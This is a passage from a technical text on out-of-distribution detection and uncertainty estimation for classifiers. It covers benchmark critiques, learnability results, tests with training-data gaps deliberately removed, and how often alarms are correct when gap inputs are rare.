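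The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU because DDU also uses softmax entropy for the inputs it accepts. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weaker than Mukhoti's networks of the same design, with about 88% accuracy on clean images instead of about 95%. But the main finding is plausible. A classifier can label a blurred photograph correctly even if it saw none in training, and it can mislabel an ambiguous digit even if it saw thousands like it. An auditor can therefore use low density as a sign of missing training data, but not of wrong answers.

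Postels and colleagues varied how strongly each method preserves distances and tested the methods on rotated digits. Preserving distances more strongly didn't reliably improve the uncertainty estimates, and DUQ's results tended to get worse (a correlation of −0.83). The researchers suspect the cause is pixel distance, which means little for images.

These methods remain in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes DUQ and DDU. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends single-network methods when speed is critical, but repeats the warning that their reliability depends on the network's design and training. It adds that these methods can't represent several distinct explanations of the same data. In the two-interval example, a density score could show that no training data lie near $x=0.5$, but not that the data allow opposite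 answers there.

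## Testing whether a detector catches inputs from the gaps

Researchers usually test a detector with a classifier trained on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and measure how well the detector separates that dataset's test images from those of a few other datasets, such as images of house numbers. Most of the AUROC and FPR@95 figures in the last three sections come from tests like this. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the choice of datasets is fairly arbitrary and that some pairs have become too easy. A pretrained vision transformer reaches an AUROC of over 0.995 when separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, but that doesn't show how it would handle a bird on an unusual background.

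Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show why success on one collection need not carry over to another. If familiar inputs have density $p_{\text{id}}$ and the unfamiliar inputs in the test have density $p_{\text{ood}}$, the best possible score is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

At any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more of the unfamiliar inputs. The best detector therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose.

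*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, gives an example with one feature. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs have mean 2 and the same spread. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, so the best detector flags large values. Its AUROC is 0.92, while a detector that flags inputs with low density under the exact familiar distribution gets 0.86. If the unfamiliar inputs have mean −2 instead, the density detector still gets 0.86, but the one that flags large values gets 0.08. A developer who chose the detector with the higher AUROC on the first test would therefore have one that almost always fails on the second.

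### Overlapping features and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't fix detectors built on a classifier, because the scores don't show whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance in feature space shows whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence shows how certain the classifier's prediction is.

In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The network had learned no features that separate dogs from cats, because telling the three training classes apart didn't require any. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

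To see how far this limits larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet classifiers to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using examples of both. Even this classifier made many errors on the harder collections. They call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better. But a real detector is at a much greater disadvantage, because it has no unfamiliar examples to learn from.

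Much of the remaining error came from features that don't help detection. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose a smaller set of directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of images could make detection worse on another, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar inputs to expect.

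Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and high on unfamiliar ones. Confidence scores separated the multi-object photographs from photographs of classes that ImageNet lacks with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and they did no better than guessing on pictures of striped textures. Across 14 networks and three collections, FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for confidence and over 60% for three other scores based on the logits.

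A high acceptance rate on data from a new source does not always mean that a detector has failed. Li and colleagues tested four scores on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar sentence pairs, all four scores also accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so its pairs are valid inputs, and accepting one is harmful only if the model's answer is wrong.

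### Remedies that depend on what the detector will meet

Adding a reject class worked only for outliers that resembled those in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the reject class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to give low-confidence predictions on photographs of other classes improved detection on most collections, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on shifted versions of CIFAR-10's own classes, including photographs from other sources and images with added noise or blur. The classifier should handle these valid inputs, so the loss of accuracy matters more in an audit than failing to detect a digit.

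Improving the density model doesn't reliably improve detection either. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in feature space, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. At every step, the model fit ImageNet worse but detected photographs of new classes better. Similarly, for flows trained on photographs of faces, AUROC on CIFAR-10 images eventually fell as the fit improved. A density model estimates only the denominator of the ratio above, and a better estimate of the denominator need not give a better ranking.

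They criticize epistemic uncertainty because it shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs don't disappear. They put a distribution over the last layer's weights in a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse.

The earlier classifier with logits $x$ and $-x$ shows how this happens. All its training data lie between −2 and 2. If the slope of the logit difference has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the averaged confidence at $x=50$ is about 0.98 (the approximation used earlier gives 0.96). A hundred times as much data between −2 and 2 would typically cut the standard deviation to 0.1, which raises the confidence at 50 to practically 1, even though there are still no examples near 50. The uncertainty disappears because the model's logits are straight lines in $x$, so data in one place determine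 its output everywhere.

More flexible models can avoid this. In the one-dimensional test of the last section, SNGP lost its uncertainty in the gap when trained on a million examples, but DUE kept it. So the criticism applies to many practical methods, but not to epistemic uncertainty in general.

### What larger pretrained models improve

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on varied data helps. Going from a ResNet-50 to the largest DINOv2 network lowered the FPR@95 of confidence from 77% to 56% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of new classes, and from 66% to 48% on textures. But some gains on ImageNet-OOD arose because the networks had already seen similar images in pretraining. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and networks pretrained on that collection did much better on ImageNet-OOD without being more accurate on ImageNet itself.

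Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) report more encouraging results in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They left pretrained networks unchanged and compared two detectors that need no labels. One fits a single Gaussian to the features of the familiar inputs, and the other trains a small diffusion model on those features. With a large DINOv3 network, the diffusion detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, close to what earlier work achieved by fine-tuning large networks on labelled images. On smaller networks, which detector did better depended on the dataset. On the largest, the two performed almost equally well, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice of detector.

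Detectors still show large failures on harder tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test set from labelling errors in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier project had not assigned to any of the thousand classes. Annotators compared each image with similar classes, using image searches and a language model's description. They found that 655 images clearly showed something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 contained a valid ImageNet object, and 980 remained ambiguous.

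Because these images come from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector can't succeed by noticing a different camera or resolution. The best classifier-based detector, which used a DINOv3 network with seven billion parameters, accepted 64.4% of them as familiar at the usual threshold. A ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. Every combination of model and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried accepted at least 51%. People had already mistaken every image in the set for a familiar class, so the set overrepresents difficult cases, and these figures don't estimate how often a detector fails in use. But they show that detectors with near-perfect results on older tests still miss many unfamiliar objects that look like familiar ones.

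Errors in a test set can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. An auditor should check for such overlap before concluding that the detector is at fault.

### New classes and gaps in known classes

Most of Li and colleagues' experiments test for new classes, such as dogs shown to a classifier of cats. An input from a gap often belongs to a known class but has an unusual combination of features, so not all of their criticisms apply equally to such inputs.

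The problem of overlapping features applies fully to inputs from the gaps, because the same feature collapse can give a waterbird on grass the features of a landbird. The drawback of outlier training also applies, because it affects valid inputs that the training data miss.

Every answer on a new class is wrong, so every input the detector accepts is an error. But the classifier may generalise correctly to a gap in a known class, so a high acceptance rate there doesn't necessarily mean many errors. Suppose the classifier answers 60 of 100 inputs from a gap correctly, and the detector accepts 50, including 45 of those answered correctly. Only five wrong answers get through, although the 50% acceptance rate looks poor.

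Whether low density marks a gap in the training data depends on which differences between inputs matter. Li and colleagues imagine training data with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model of individual breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the density of each cat breed. They treat this result as a failure because the detector in their example is meant to find other animals. For an audit of breeds it would be a success, because each dog breed has a hundredth as many examples as each cat breed.

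OOD tests are also a poor way to judge epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues measured how well 14 methods identified *regret*, the classifier's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. They used images that many people had labelled, so the spread of labels showed the right probabilities. The ranking was largely unlike the one for OOD detection, and some methods ranked near the top on one and near the bottom on the other.

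However, regret can be low in a gap by luck. In the earlier two-interval example, a classifier with its boundary at zero has no regret at $x=0.5$ if the true boundary is also at zero, even though the data don't determine where the true boundary is. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, instead average the loss over all the rules that the data leave plausible. If the true boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the answer at $x=0.5$ has a 25% chance of being wrong, compared with zero at $x=1.5$, where there are data. This average is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it depends on which rules the auditor considers plausible to begin with.

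### When detection is learnable

Theorists have studied whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In the standard setting, the algorithm is trained on samples from the familiar distribution and must then separate new familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It is given a set of possible pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution, but not which pair it will face. Detection is *learnable* if, for every pair in the set, the algorithm can with high probability get as close as required to the lowest possible error.

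Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible in several settings. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm works for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Even without overlap, learning is impossible for the usual limited families of detectors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, and notes that the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in some practical cases.

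Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two versions of the problem. In the stricter version, one sample size, fixed in advance, must be enough for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. In the looser version, the algorithm must eventually stop and succeed, but it can take far longer on some pairs than on others. The table gives their results, all for pairs whose supports don't overlap.

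| Further assumption | Learnable? | With a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The supports are more than a distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar support has a limited diameter |
| The density of the familiar or of the unfamiliar inputs changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar support has a limited diameter |
| The familiar support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
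| The familiar support is convex and its inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have separate supports, the training samples may not be enough to separate them. Suppose 1,000 training inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1. Their distribution could cover the whole interval or produce only a billion particular values in it. The samples would look the same, since 1,000 draws from a billion values almost never repeat. In the second case, unfamiliar inputs could lie anywhere between those values. A detector that accepts the spaces between the samples would miss these inputs, while one that rejects the spaces would wrongly reject familiar inputs in the first case.

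If the supports of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than $\tau$ apart, a detector can work by accepting only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input. It errs only by rejecting familiar inputs that are farther than $\tau$ from every example, and these become rarer as the training set grows.

The number of examples this takes can be enormous. A $15\times15$ grid divides a square with sides of length 1 into 225 cells. With $\tau=0.1$, any two points in the same cell are close enough, so the rule can wrongly reject a familiar input only if its cell contains no examples. A cell with probability $p$ adds at most $p(1-p)^n\le 1/(en)$ to the expected share of such errors, where $e\approx2.72$. About 8,300 examples are enough to keep this share below 1%. In 20 dimensions, the same argument needs $45^{20}\approx10^{33}$ cells and over $10^{34}$ examples.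 Real data usually fill only a small part of the space and so require far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't give that number.

An auditor cannot tell from the training set whether every unfamiliar input is at least $\tau$ away. The convexity assumption is a bigger problem, because a convex support has no gaps in its interior, so a detector that relies on it would accept everything between two clusters. The positive results therefore show what must be true for a detector to work, but the auditor has to check separately whether it is true for the gap in question.

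### Tests with known gaps

The most direct check is to create a gap on purpose. Wizgall and colleagues did this with 13 real tabular datasets for regression. They sorted the rows of each dataset by Mahalanobis distance from the average row and divided them into five equal groups. One training set had equal shares from all five groups. The other had the same number of rows but none from the outermost group, so about 20% of the evaluation rows lay in a region with no training data.

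They also replaced the real target values with artificial ones. For each task, they drew a random function from a known distribution, calculated its value for each row and added known noise. This let them work out which functions remained plausible given the training rows, and so how uncertain a model should be at each evaluation row. Across 312 combinations of settings, the rank correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the 17 methods. A version of SNGP was one of the two best. Spectral normalisation raised the correlation by about 0.1 for four methods that use a single network's features, but didn't help ensembles. This result supports spectral normalisation more clearly than the image experiments did, perhaps because distances between table rows mean more than distances between pixels.

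Removing the outermost fifth leaves a gap that is fairly easy to detect, since distance from the average row is enough to find it. A further experiment by Wizgall and colleagues shows how much harder a missing combination can be to detect. They trained on chemical measurements of white wines and used red wines as the unfamiliar inputs, then repeated the test with red and white wines matched by their distance from the training data. The table gives the AUROCs.

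| Method | All wines | Wines matched by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

After matching, the red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine could separate them easily, but the detectors mostly couldn't. The ensemble also overtook methods that had beaten it on the full set of wines. A detector that passes a test with distant inputs may therefore be almost useless for catching combinations missing from the training data.

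An auditor can run a similar test on a classifier's own training data:

1. Choose several groups that resemble the suspected gaps, such as all landbirds on water.
2. Remove one group from the training set, retrain the classifier and refit the detector.
3. Set the threshold on held-out inputs from the groups that remain.
4. Measure how many inputs from the removed group the detector flags, using examples that weren't in the original training set either.
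5. Repeat the measurement with a classifier and detector trained on the full data.

The last step, checking how often the detector flags the same kind of input when the training set includes it, is easy to overlook. If the detector flags 40% of landbirds on water after they are removed from the training set and 35% when they are included, it is mostly reacting to something else, such as glare on the water, and only the five-point difference is due to the missing data.

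If the network was pretrained, it may have seen similar images even after the team removes a group from its own data. The test then measures how well the detector handles a gap in the team's data, which may be easier than handling something the network has never seen. The team also shouldn't assume that results from one removed group apply to the others, as the wine example shows.

### Near-OOD sets and generated probes

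Withholding whole classes from the same dataset is an older way to make a test harder. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, compared how well detectors catch images from other datasets and images from withheld classes, using ImageNet and a large collection of scenes. Special training methods helped less on these large datasets when the unfamiliar images came from withheld classes. This test is useful for new classes, but it doesn't show whether a detector notices a known class in an unusual setting.

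Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues trained one GAN to make images that look like the training data but show none of its classes, and another to change an image's appearance while keeping its class. They measured whether an image still belonged to a known class using the mutual information of an ensemble of networks, which is high when the networks disagree. Strong detectors did consistently worse on these images than on the usual test datasets.

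In one study, images without a known class were kept only if an ensemble of networks disagreed about them by an amount within a chosen range. This excluded images on which all the networks confidently agreed, which are the ones a detector is most likely to miss. An auditor should therefore avoid choosing probes with the score being tested or a similar one.

Probes from the earlier coverage searches don't have this problem if the auditor draws them without regard to the classifier. Once people have labelled the probes and checked that they are valid, the auditor can compare the detector's decisions with the classifier's answers. In the earlier example, the classifier was confident and wrong on 55 of 80 probes of waterbirds on grass. Suppose the detector flags 30 of these 55. It then catches 55% of the confident errors, give or take about 13 percentage points if the probes are independent.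 The other 25 errors would reach users. Any flags on the ten probes that the classifier answered confidently and correctly would be unnecessary refusals.

The earlier check for generator traces applies here too, since the 55% means little if the detector also flags many ordinary images that have passed through the generator.

### False alarms when gap inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from a gap, and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of all other inputs. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 come from the gap and 80 of them raise an alarm. The other 99,900 raise 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

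$$\frac{80}{80+4{,}995}\approx1.6\%.$$

This would count as a good detector, because its FPR@95 is only 20%. The best classifier-based detector on Fi-ImageNet-1k detects 35.6% of unfamiliar images at the same threshold, and about 0.7% of its alarms would be correct.

The share of alarms that are right rises quickly as gap inputs become more common. In the Good–Turing example, 3% of new records fell in empty bins, and at that rate a third of the 80% detector's alarms would be right. An auditor should therefore estimate how common gap inputs are before deciding whether a detector is worth using.

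Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more inputs from the gap. If one input in 1,000 comes from the gap, a detector that still catches 80% of gap inputs must flag no more than 0.08% of other inputs for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Most papers don't report results at false-alarm rates this low, and measuring them takes a lot of data, since even 10,000 held-out familiar inputs would produce only about eight false alarms.

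A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still help a data team find a gap. Suppose all the gap inputs in the example are waterbirds on grass. They make up 80 of the 5,075 flagged inputs and 20 of the 94,925 others, so they are about 75 times as common among the flagged ones. If the team groups the flagged inputs by similarity and compares how common each group is among the flagged inputs and among the rest, the waterbirds should stand out. If the team instead used the detector to refuse individual inputs, people would have to handle 5,075 cases to prevent at most 80 errors, and fewer if the classifier would have answered some of those 80 correctly.
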